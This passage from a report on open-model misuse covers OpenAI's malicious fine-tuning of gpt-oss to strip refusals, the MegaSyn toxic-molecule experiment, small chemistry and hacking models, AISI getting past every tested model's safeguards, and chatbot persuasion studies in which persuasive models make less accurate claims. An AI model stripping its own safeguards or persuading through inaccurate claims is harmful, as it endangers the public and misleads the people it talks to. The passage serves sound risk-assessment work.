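Neither Normann and colleagues nor the CTF-Dojo researchers tested their specialist models on an attack as long as The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 93.1% of the time would finish such an attack one time in ten. The 4B model had a similar success rate, 93.3%, but on only one kind of step and on machines much like those in its training. A 32-step attack involves many other kinds of step.

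In an attack, other software can pass a specialist model only the steps it does well. Microsoft already divides defensive work this way. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which handles 90% of routine scanning for flaws and leaves the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4, at half the cost of Microsoft's previous system. Microsoft trained the model on decades of its own security data, which an attacker would not have. An attacker could still copy the arrangement by using a small model for frequent, easily checked steps and a large open model for planning. That would save money and keep some of the work private, but the attack would still depend on the large model wherever the small one failed.

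## OpenAI's attempt to make its own open model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that anyone else could do with it. OpenAI used its own best training methods on the model, which has 117 billion parameters. Avery had tried something similar with $1,500 and a 7B model.

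*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI did this. Developers of open models had usually estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests, but that count describes only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the model as an attacker would, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained away the refusals, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without damaging the model's general ability. Then they trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

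OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High", a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI compared the trained versions with o3, its own closed model, which it had placed below High. In biology, it also compared them with the leading open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but OpenAI did not try to bring gpt-oss up to High in that area because the model was too far below it.

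### Biology

OpenAI used four main written biology tests. Wallace and colleagues show most of the scores only in charts, so the model scores below come from Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary whose decimals may be inaccurate. The expert scores come from OpenAI.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after training | Best other open model | o3 | Expert benchmark |
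|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on know-how, multiple choice | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% | 76.9% | 80% |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 0% | 71.5% | 76.8% | 72.0% | About 20% |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 26.5% | 28.2% | 23.8% | 39.2% | 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 32.2% | 36.4% |

The trained model averaged about 50% over the four tests and o3 about 55%. Sources differ on which model led on the first test. Wallace and colleagues put the trained model one point ahead in their text, but the model card ranks o3 first, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a 1.2-point lead for o3. A one-point gap in either direction is probably noise.

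The largest gain was on the long-answer questions, and it came mostly from removing refusals. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and it scored 62.5% after OpenAI trained it not to refuse. Adding a web browser then raised scores by about four points on average across the four tests, and the extra biology training raised them by about two. Most of the dangerous capability OpenAI could bring out was therefore already in the general model or on the internet.

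The biology training helped least with finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill OpenAI most wanted to improve. The model had been furthest behind experts at this in early experiments, so OpenAI added training aimed at it. On the published procedures, the finished model scored only 1.7 percentage points higher than the released one, which is about two more correct answers out of 108. That closed 13% of the gap between the released model and o3, compared with 87% on the know-how test. The median expert scored 42%, well above both models.

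SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, ran four further tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The scores in Paper Notes match this on three of the tests. On the fourth, which covered virology, the trained model scored 36.4%, below DeepSeek's 44.8%, and the biology version of gpt-oss did worse than the version with only its refusals removed. With 101 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance, but the scores give no sign that the training helped in virology.

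OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by filtering hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little from putting such data back, which would mean that removing it had given little protection, at least on these tests.

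### Hacking

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on a separate set of professional-level challenges. It scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI, and slightly above the released model, though within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

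Removing refusals and browsing the web had both helped in biology, but neither was much use for hacking. The released model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try its browser in 74% of attempts, and what it found online helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more practice on hacking problems changed little.

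They also estimated how far an attacker could get by trying again and again. Their formula for the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts is

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when it is smaller, a model that has failed once tends to fail again for the same reason. If p is 0.1 and α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success is 65% instead of nearly 100%. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

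By training a 4B model for one kind of Linux attack, Normann and colleagues gained far more than OpenAI did. Their model started out much weaker and learned a single, repetitive task, while OpenAI started with a strong model and tested it on varied, difficult problems. OpenAI's later work also suggests that the task matters more than the model. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models adapted to judge whether a text breaks a given set of rules. On a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every rule correctly, they scored 46.3% and 43.6%, both higher than the much more capable GPT-5 Thinking. So gpt-oss could be trained to outperform a frontier model on a narrow task, but professional hacking was too broad for it.

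### The "High" threshold

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the trained model did not reach High in either field. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides by "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them.

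METR reports that o3 had already beaten the expert benchmarks on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published procedures. The trained gpt-oss also far outscored the experts on a test of long answers about every stage of a biological threat, from idea to release. The case for keeping it below High therefore rests largely on its weakness at troubleshooting, which is reasonable to emphasise because a novice in a laboratory will mostly need help when something goes wrong. But a company that gave more weight to planning and written knowledge could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same scores.

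METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its review before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

The answer to the second question, whether gpt-oss would advance the open frontier, depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the trained gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, which came close enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would add little. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like more of an advance. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same malicious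 training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. That would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller still. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can miss risk that builds up over successive releases.

### How much the experiment can rule out

Few attackers could match OpenAI's budget, staff and training software. If OpenAI couldn't make gpt-oss much better at hacking in 2025, a small criminal group probably couldn't have done it by the same means. The experiment is much stronger evidence about misuse than a count of how often the model refuses harmful requests.

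But attackers can keep working on the weights after the point where OpenAI had to stop, using better data, better software or a stronger teacher model. Wallace and colleagues say they did not fully explore several options, including larger collections of expert material, more elaborate software around the model and further pre-training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR notes another route that OpenAI left out of scope. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

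The tests also measure written answers, not hands-on laboratory work. The trial that CSIS describes found no significant benefit from AI in that work. Because gpt-oss can't process images, it couldn't look at a photograph of a failed experiment. However, the definition of High in biology covers help to novices, not to trained biologists.

The experiment provides less evidence about chemical risks than about biological ones. OpenAI's framework groups the two together, so the official finding covers both. The training material included some chemistry, but all the risk tests reported for the category were about biology. Refusals are probably easy to remove for chemistry too, and a browser probably also helps with finding chemical facts. But a low score at correcting biological procedures is much weaker evidence about correcting chemical ones, and someone making a chemical weapon faces different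 practical barriers, such as obtaining the ingredients.

### Open models since then

The hacking results are now out of date. The trained gpt-oss couldn't complete an easy cyber range in 2025. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that AISI found to be about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.

The position in biology is less clear. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss. If open models trail closed ones in biology by up to ten months, as they have in AISI's hacking tests, some would have reached that system's level by about May 2026. This is a guess, because the lag may differ between the two fields. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5, a newer closed model, with the biological filters switched off. They exceeded all its expert human scores on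 written tests of biological knowledge. A developer that repeated OpenAI's experiment today would start with a much stronger model than gpt-oss and might well get a different result.

Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that developers should treat this kind of worst-case test as necessary before any open release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model can do. Published examples from 2026 are hard to find, although developers may have run such tests without announcing them. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material measured how much ability the developer could remove, rather than how much a user could restore.

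Outside researchers can do part of this testing. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues published software for measuring how much more dangerous an open model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. They tried it on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, using tests of hacking and of biological and chemical knowledge. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capability more in larger models than in smaller ones.

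### OpenAI's warning about small models

That finding is about older models, and small models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, "even small-scale open-source models" may reach High. The threshold for High is a fixed amount of help to an attacker, while the model size needed for any given ability has been shrinking. Given the short lag Epoch AI found for models that run on a consumer graphics card, small open-source models could pass the threshold soon after large models do.

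Small models may struggle with biology for longer than with mathematics, because biology requires so many facts. OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It slightly outscored the larger model on a 2025 mathematics competition when both could use tools (98.7% against 97.9%), but it correctly answered only 6.7% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 16.8% for the larger model. A browser can supply many of the missing facts, though the searches would leave records outside the user's computer. OpenAI did not report giving the smaller model the malicious training, so the experiment doesn't show how dangerous that model could become.

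Once small models reach High, a developer will have few ways to release them safely. Wallace and colleagues suggest research into models that resist harmful retraining, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks. Models that resist retraining are far from ready. According to Tse and colleagues, the available safeguards typically fail against the many ways of altering an open model, including fine-tuning it, merging it with another model and distilling it into a new one.

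## Toxic-molecule generators and chemistry models

In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, made its molecule-design program look for poisons instead. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made, and several other known chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues described the experiment in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022.

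A Swiss government laboratory had asked the company to speak at a conference on how people might misuse new technology. The program, called MegaSyn, proposes molecules that look like ones a chemist could make. Other models score each molecule by predicting its properties, and MegaSyn then searches for higher-scoring ones. Predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score, but for the conference Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring so that toxicity raised it.

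MegaSyn is a strictly specialist model that designs molecules but can't explain how to make them. The six hours cover only the time it took to run. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company had already used MegaSyn to design possible drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, so it had most of what it needed. Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) suggests that anyone with basic coding skills and free online data could do the same. Similar software is freely available, but a beginner would struggle to tell a good list of molecules from a bad one.

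### What the list of molecules did not establish

Urbina and colleagues deliberately stopped after generating the list. They didn't check whether anyone could make the new molecules, and they didn't make or test any. Some may be impossible to produce, and others may break down too quickly to store. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many molecules it then produces, but not that the molecules are toxic.

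The program predicted that many of them would be more toxic than VX, but there are statistical reasons to expect those predictions to be too high. A molecule can get a very high score because it is very toxic or because the model has made a large error in that direction, and picking the highest scores out of a huge number of candidates selects for both. If true toxicity and the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and the errors average zero, then

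expected true toxicity = average + r × (predicted toxicity − average)

Here r is the variance of true toxicity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. As an invented example, suppose the two variances are equal, so r is one half. The best estimate for a molecule predicted to be 4 units above average would then be only 2 units above average. The real errors may have been larger, because the new molecules were very different from the ones the toxicity model was trained on, and models tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar material.

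The known chemical weapons on the list are evidence in the other direction. They were not in the training data, so the program had generated some real poisons that it hadn't been trained on. But this is less surprising because Urbina and colleagues had steered it towards compounds like VX, and they didn't report what share of the 40,000 were known weapons.

### Whether an attacker needs a new poison

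Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, objected that attackers do not need a new compound because the old ones are deadly enough. The Japan Times (2022) quotes him as saying they could "save themselves a lot of trouble" by making a known nerve agent. In the three-step example, someone willing to use a known agent has already completed the design step, so a better design program adds almost nothing to their chance of success.

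A new compound might still appeal to someone who wants to avoid detection. Radiolab's presenter, summarising Ekins, says weapons made from unknown molecules would be untraceable, undiagnosable and incurable. That seems overstated for molecules designed to resemble VX. A poison that acts on the same target in the body would probably cause similar symptoms, and doctors already know how to recognise and treat nerve-agent poisoning.

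Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, raised a more practical objection. Scientists in past programmes often tried and failed to make small changes to existing agents, even with plenty of support. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Radiolab that the commentary was "a little bit too alarmist" and compared the 40,000 molecules to lists of ingredients for elaborate cakes that only an excellent chef with a full kitchen could bake.

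Governments can employ expert chemists, as Radiolab's presenter points out, but a government with that much expertise has less need of MegaSyn. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents decades before software like this existed. A state that wants design software can also build its own, whatever restrictions private companies adopt. Such software is therefore most likely to matter to a capable state that wants a new agent for a specific reason, and even then it would save only some of the work.

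Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the speed of the search could still accelerate weapons development. This is possible, but producing 40,000 candidates in a night doesn't speed up a programme that can make and test only a few a month. Faster design helps more if the predictions are good enough for chemists to choose which few to try, but the experiment didn't test whether they were.

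Urbina and Ekins replied that they saw their work as a first step in drawing attention to the problem. They suggested screening people before giving them access to sensitive models and data, and offering models through an online service that could limit what users generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such rules would be premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. The rules would also do little about the open software that people already have.

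*When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes this kind of response on different grounds. It argues that good intentions and better training for scientists are not enough, and that governing dangerous research requires attention to the social setting in which scientists work. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals illustrates the concern. Its staff had worked with toxicity models for years, but nobody there had considered the possible misuse until the invitation arrived.

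The company kept control of the results. White House officials asked for the list after a briefing in March 2022, and Ekins refused to hand it over. The file stayed encrypted on a computer without an internet connection. This protects the list, but the commentary had already made the idea public.

### Language models on chemistry and biology questions

Making a chemical weapon involves solving many practical problems, and a language model could help with more of them than a molecule generator can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the most useful public comparison between human experts and models, covering models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology and gave them to models and to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. The questions covered subjects such as experiment design,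 laboratory techniques and troubleshooting failed experiments.

AISI's summary says that models now outperform PhD-level experts in "chemistry & biology", but the largest leads it reports are in biology.

| Test | Experts' score | Best models' lead over experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, all questions | 38% | About 60% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% |
| Chemistry, all questions | 48% | Not given |
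| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Not given |

The leads are relative to the experts' scores, so a 60% lead over 38% means a score of about 61%, and a 90% lead over 44% means about 84%. For chemistry, AISI says only that performance is "quickly catching up". It also says that every frontier model it tests now beats the experts at troubleshooting, but it doesn't separate the two subjects. The models are therefore probably ahead of the chemists too, but by a smaller margin on the general questions.

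These scores measure written answers to ordinary scientific questions, and other language models graded the troubleshooting answers. AISI is still working on how to check that such grading is reliable. PhD chemists may also score badly on questions outside their narrow specialities, so a model that beats the average expert doesn't necessarily know more than a team of specialists. But the results suggest that people can get good troubleshooting advice without knowing a trained chemist.

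Newer models can also work from photographs, unlike the text-only gpt-oss. In mid-2025 AISI found models that answered a novice's questions about laboratory pictures better than experts did. AISI built these tests on its protocol-writing tasks, which cover biology. The same ability might help a novice in chemistry, but AISI gives no separate score for chemistry.

Controlled trials of people using AI are also concentrated in biology. In AISI's protocol-writing study, a frontier model raised non-experts' odds of successfully writing a protocol for work with viruses 4.7-fold. AISI gives a range of 2.8 to 7.9, presumably the 95% confidence interval. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If a hypothetical 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 34% with AI, not 47%.

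AISI also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Determination may explain some of this link, since more determined novices probably ask more questions and also do better work. The laboratory trial with 153 participants compared people with and without AI and found no significant effect.

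A comparable public trial in chemistry is hard to find. One reason may be that biological agents can spread from person to person, so evaluators see them as the greater danger and study them first. In its safety policy, Anthropic, like OpenAI, has grouped chemical risks with biological ones, in a category that also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. A company can therefore put a model in the higher-risk class mainly because of its biology results, and readers learn little about what it can do in chemistry.

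*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of the field, argues that general models are gradually overcoming the practical barriers to chemical misuse, including the need for hands-on expertise. However, its evidence that models help non-experts acquire such expertise comes from evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 for biological threats. Troubleshooting skill may well carry over from biology to chemistry, but the size of the benefit could be quite different because growing a virus and producing a chemical fail for different reasons.

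Chemistry may also be less well protected. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. For biological misuse, this took an expert 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. Companies have focused most of their safeguard work on biological misuse, and AISI says safeguards on other subjects are often much easier to get past. It doesn't give a figure for chemistry. If chemical requests are among the easier ones, a frontier model's practical advantage over an open model with no safeguards is larger in chemistry than in biology, because an attacker can get more of its answers.

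Safeguards on a frontier model may not stop open models from acquiring its chemistry skills. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in January 2026 that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless chemistry answers closed roughly 40% of the gap on hazardous tasks. This weakens the argument that a model's refusals limit what others can gain by training on its answers, although doing better on such tasks is far from producing a finished weapon.

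### A small chemistry model that beat general ones

Ordinary drug research gives a better idea of what a small chemistry model can do. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) introduced ether0 in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. This 24-billion-parameter model from the American research organisation FutureHouse reads a question in plain English, reasons about it and answers with a molecule or a reaction. They trained it on 640,730 problems, such as changing a molecule's solubility, predicting a reaction's product and working out a compound's structure from limited information.

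The training combined copying with automatic checks, much as VibeThinker-3B's did. Narayanan and colleagues first fine-tuned an open model from the French company Mistral on 14,021 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1. R1 got less than 1% of the answers right on many of the tasks, so the model learned from it how to set out reasoning rather than how to get the chemistry right. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train seven specialists, each for one task or a group of related tasks. They trained a single model on 186,010 of the specialists' good answers and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

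ether0 beat all the general models in the comparison, including Claude and OpenAI's o1, on every type of question that required it to produce its own answer. It also beat models built for chemistry. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%. When the prompt included one worked example, ether0 overtook all the frontier models tested.

Narayanan and colleagues also report that ether0 beat human experts, but the comparison is weak. The experts were four contractors who could use drawing software but could not search the internet or a chemical database. A working chemist would normally search both.

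ether0 needed few training examples for some tasks. It predicted the products of reactions with 70% accuracy after seeing 46,000 examples, while an older specialist program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions scored 64.1% on the same test. When the researchers retrained the older program on ether0's smaller dataset, it never passed 30%. Some of ether0's advantage probably came from the general training Mistral had already done, since the older program had to learn everything from the reactions. The test questions also resembled ether0's training data more closely than they resembled the data used to train the older program for its 64.1% score.

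A computer can check whether a proposed molecule has the right formula, so Narayanan and colleagues could generate plenty of practice questions of that type. Many effects on the body can't be calculated accurately, so for these ether0 was trained on multiple-choice questions whose answers were known from experiments. These made up only about 2.5% of the training set, and ether0 had no advantage over o1 on them without a worked example. A cheap chemistry specialist is therefore likely to be strongest where software can check the answer, and weaker at predicting what a new substance will do to a person.

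Even a good automatic check can be misleading. Some of ether0's checks, including the one for solubility, were predictive models. During training, ether0 sometimes gave answers that passed the checks but contained chemical features the researchers considered undesirable, so they filtered these out and added a reward for more sensible molecules. MegaSyn's toxicity scores have the same weakness, because a program that searches for high scores also finds molecules that were mistakenly scored too high.

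ether0 was not as cheap as Avery's malware model. The last stage of training alone used 384 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips for four days, or about 36,900 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $74,000, and each of the seven specialists had used another 24 to 72 chips. Running the finished model is much cheaper. At four bits per parameter it would take up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card, and FutureHouse has released the weights.

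Training on chemistry removed ether0's ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions, and it never learned to use other software. Narayanan and colleagues don't expect it to do well outside the organic molecules it trained on. Someone stuck halfway through a laboratory procedure would get more help from a general model that can discuss the problem. General models have improved greatly since o1, so ether0 may no longer lead even on the tasks it trained on.

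### From a design to a chemical attack

A person with a design still has to obtain materials, produce the substance, handle it safely and deliver it to the intended victims. Governments control the trade in many relevant chemicals, production takes equipment and practical skill, and mistakes can injure the people doing the work. Even a very toxic substance does little harm if it doesn't reach many people. The review of general-purpose models lists specialised equipment, regulated materials and hands-on expertise as current limits on the risk.

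Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known group to have completed all of these steps without a state behind it. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. They had killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* uses the cult as its example of an attacker with moderate resources, between an ordinary member of the public and a state. The paper describes such a group as having committed, fairly knowledgeable members and some access to laboratory equipment or computing.

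Aum had recruited trained scientists, and it spent years and millions of dollars on a purpose-built plant that never worked at the planned scale. The sarin it used in Tokyo was impure and crudely released, which probably saved many lives. The cult's difficulties were in producing and delivering sarin, which chemists had known about since the 1930s. It did not need to discover a new agent, so a program like MegaSyn would have been almost no use to it.

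A general model with expert-level troubleshooting skill might have been more useful, since the cult had the money, staff and time to act on good advice, but it is impossible to tell from one case how much more. Aum's scientists could read the technical literature and consult each other, and some of their problems came from haste and poor organisation. A small group without trained chemists would need much more help, and would still have to do the dangerous physical work itself.

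Toxic-molecule generators and models that give troubleshooting advice therefore call for different precautions. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* looks at ways to stop people from designing new toxic molecules, including withholding sensitive data from the models. According to the paper, states could still rebuild the data and models. Such measures might stop a group like Aum from designing a new agent, but they would not stop it from making an existing one. Safeguards on troubleshooting advice address a more likely problem, but they are hard to design because most of that advice is also useful to honest chemists.

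### The chemical weapons treaty and AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including new molecules designed with a computer, whether or not the chemical appears on the treaty's lists. The lists still matter because countries and inspectors rely on them for much of the routine work of declaring and inspecting chemicals.

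The OPCW treats AI as both a risk and a possible aid to its work. In October 2024 it held a conference in Morocco on how AI could help countries carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its scientific advisers have since set up a temporary working group on the technology. These are efforts to understand the problem and don't limit which models companies or universities may release.

China has taken a similar line. At a workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou in September 2026, Xie Yuansheng, a vice minister of industry, said AI had brought opportunities and challenges for enforcing the treaty. He offered to work with other countries on AI "public goods" for preventing chemical weapons and to help developing countries catch up in digital skills, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). The workshop included lectures and a tabletop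 exercise, and had nearly 50 participants from 31 countries, according to a Chinese-language report by 周 (2026), *我国将打造更多禁化武履约领域人工智能公共产品*. Training inspectors and regulators is sensible, but it doesn't affect what someone can do with a model on a private computer.

Controls on materials and production matter more because they apply whichever model an attacker uses. They also cost money, and Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An attacker who obtained a finished weapon from an old stockpile would not need AI to design or produce one.

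## Small models that persuade, and propaganda run on private models

Persuasion is far easier to test than hacking or chemical weapons, because volunteers can say what they think before and after talking to a chatbot. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this method to test 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. They also trained a small open model until it was about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's frontier models. The team included researchers from AISI, Oxford and MIT, and *Science* published the results in December 2025.

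### How the experiments measured persuasion

Participants rated their agreement with statements about a British political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the issue by text with a model that had instructions to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's effect as

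effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in a control group

An effect of 9 points means people ended up an average of 9 points closer to the model's side. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees.

| Change to the model | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
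| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Adding a second model that picks the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | 0.26, within the margin of error |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |

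Larger models were more persuasive, but OpenAI's unexplained changes to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training compute would. The later version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger, shifted them by 10.5 and about 9. Tailoring arguments to each participant added no more than a point, even when the model had their age, gender, politics and reasons for their opinion. This is reassuring, since many people had expected personalised arguments to be the main danger.

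### The small model that caught up

The small model was the 8B version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which can run on a laptop once compressed. It moved people about 6 points before any training in persuasion and about 9 points afterwards, which was at least as far as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them. GPT-4o had used an estimated 51 times as much training compute, an advantage worth about 2.7 points at the rate in the table, so the persuasion training roughly cancelled it out. The small model still fell well short of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Training closed about half of that gap, though the scores come from different experiments.

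Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". But fine-tuning the Llama models themselves made them barely more persuasive. The gain came from a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's own service on 56,283 conversations, that read several possible replies and chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind. The complete system therefore depended on a frontier model, and nobody could have run it privately. An open model could probably learn to choose the replies, but the experiments used only GPT-4o for this.

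Training data is another obstacle. Avery's malware model could practise against Defender as often as the hardware allowed, but only a person can report a change of mind. At an assumed £12 an hour, paying participants for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. A model trained to predict these reactions can then serve as an automatic check, and anyone who obtains a copy avoids that cost.

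### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the later version of GPT-4o than for the earlier one. When told to use facts and evidence, the later version was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions, perhaps because a model that has to give a lot of evidence runs out of facts it knows.

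How persuasive a model was depended on how many claims it made, whether true or false. Lying itself doesn't seem to have helped. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Small models recall facts poorly, which holds them back in biology and general science but may matter much less for persuasion. The small Llama model got roughly 30% of its claims wrong, about the same share as GPT-4.5.

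### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The same group has since compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, as well as canvassers from a British fundraising company, and paid the best persuaders bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

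| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Frontier AI models | About 14 |

The AI models won mainly because they wrote so much so quickly. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The comparison somewhat favoured AI, because people couldn't paste in prepared material or type while waiting for a reply.

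This study tested only frontier models, so it doesn't show how a small one would do against a debater. But a small model can also write much faster than a person. The trained Llama model's 9 points would put it close to the elite debaters, although the two studies used different issues and control groups.

AI also did better at raising money. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants gave real money, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice.

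Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in a companion study in Nature, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. Changing what people do may also take a different approach. The 2026 study cites work by some of the same researchers in which a model's effect on opinions could be unrelated to its effect on actions, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. A small model trained to change survey ratings might therefore be poor at winning votes.

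### How long the effects last

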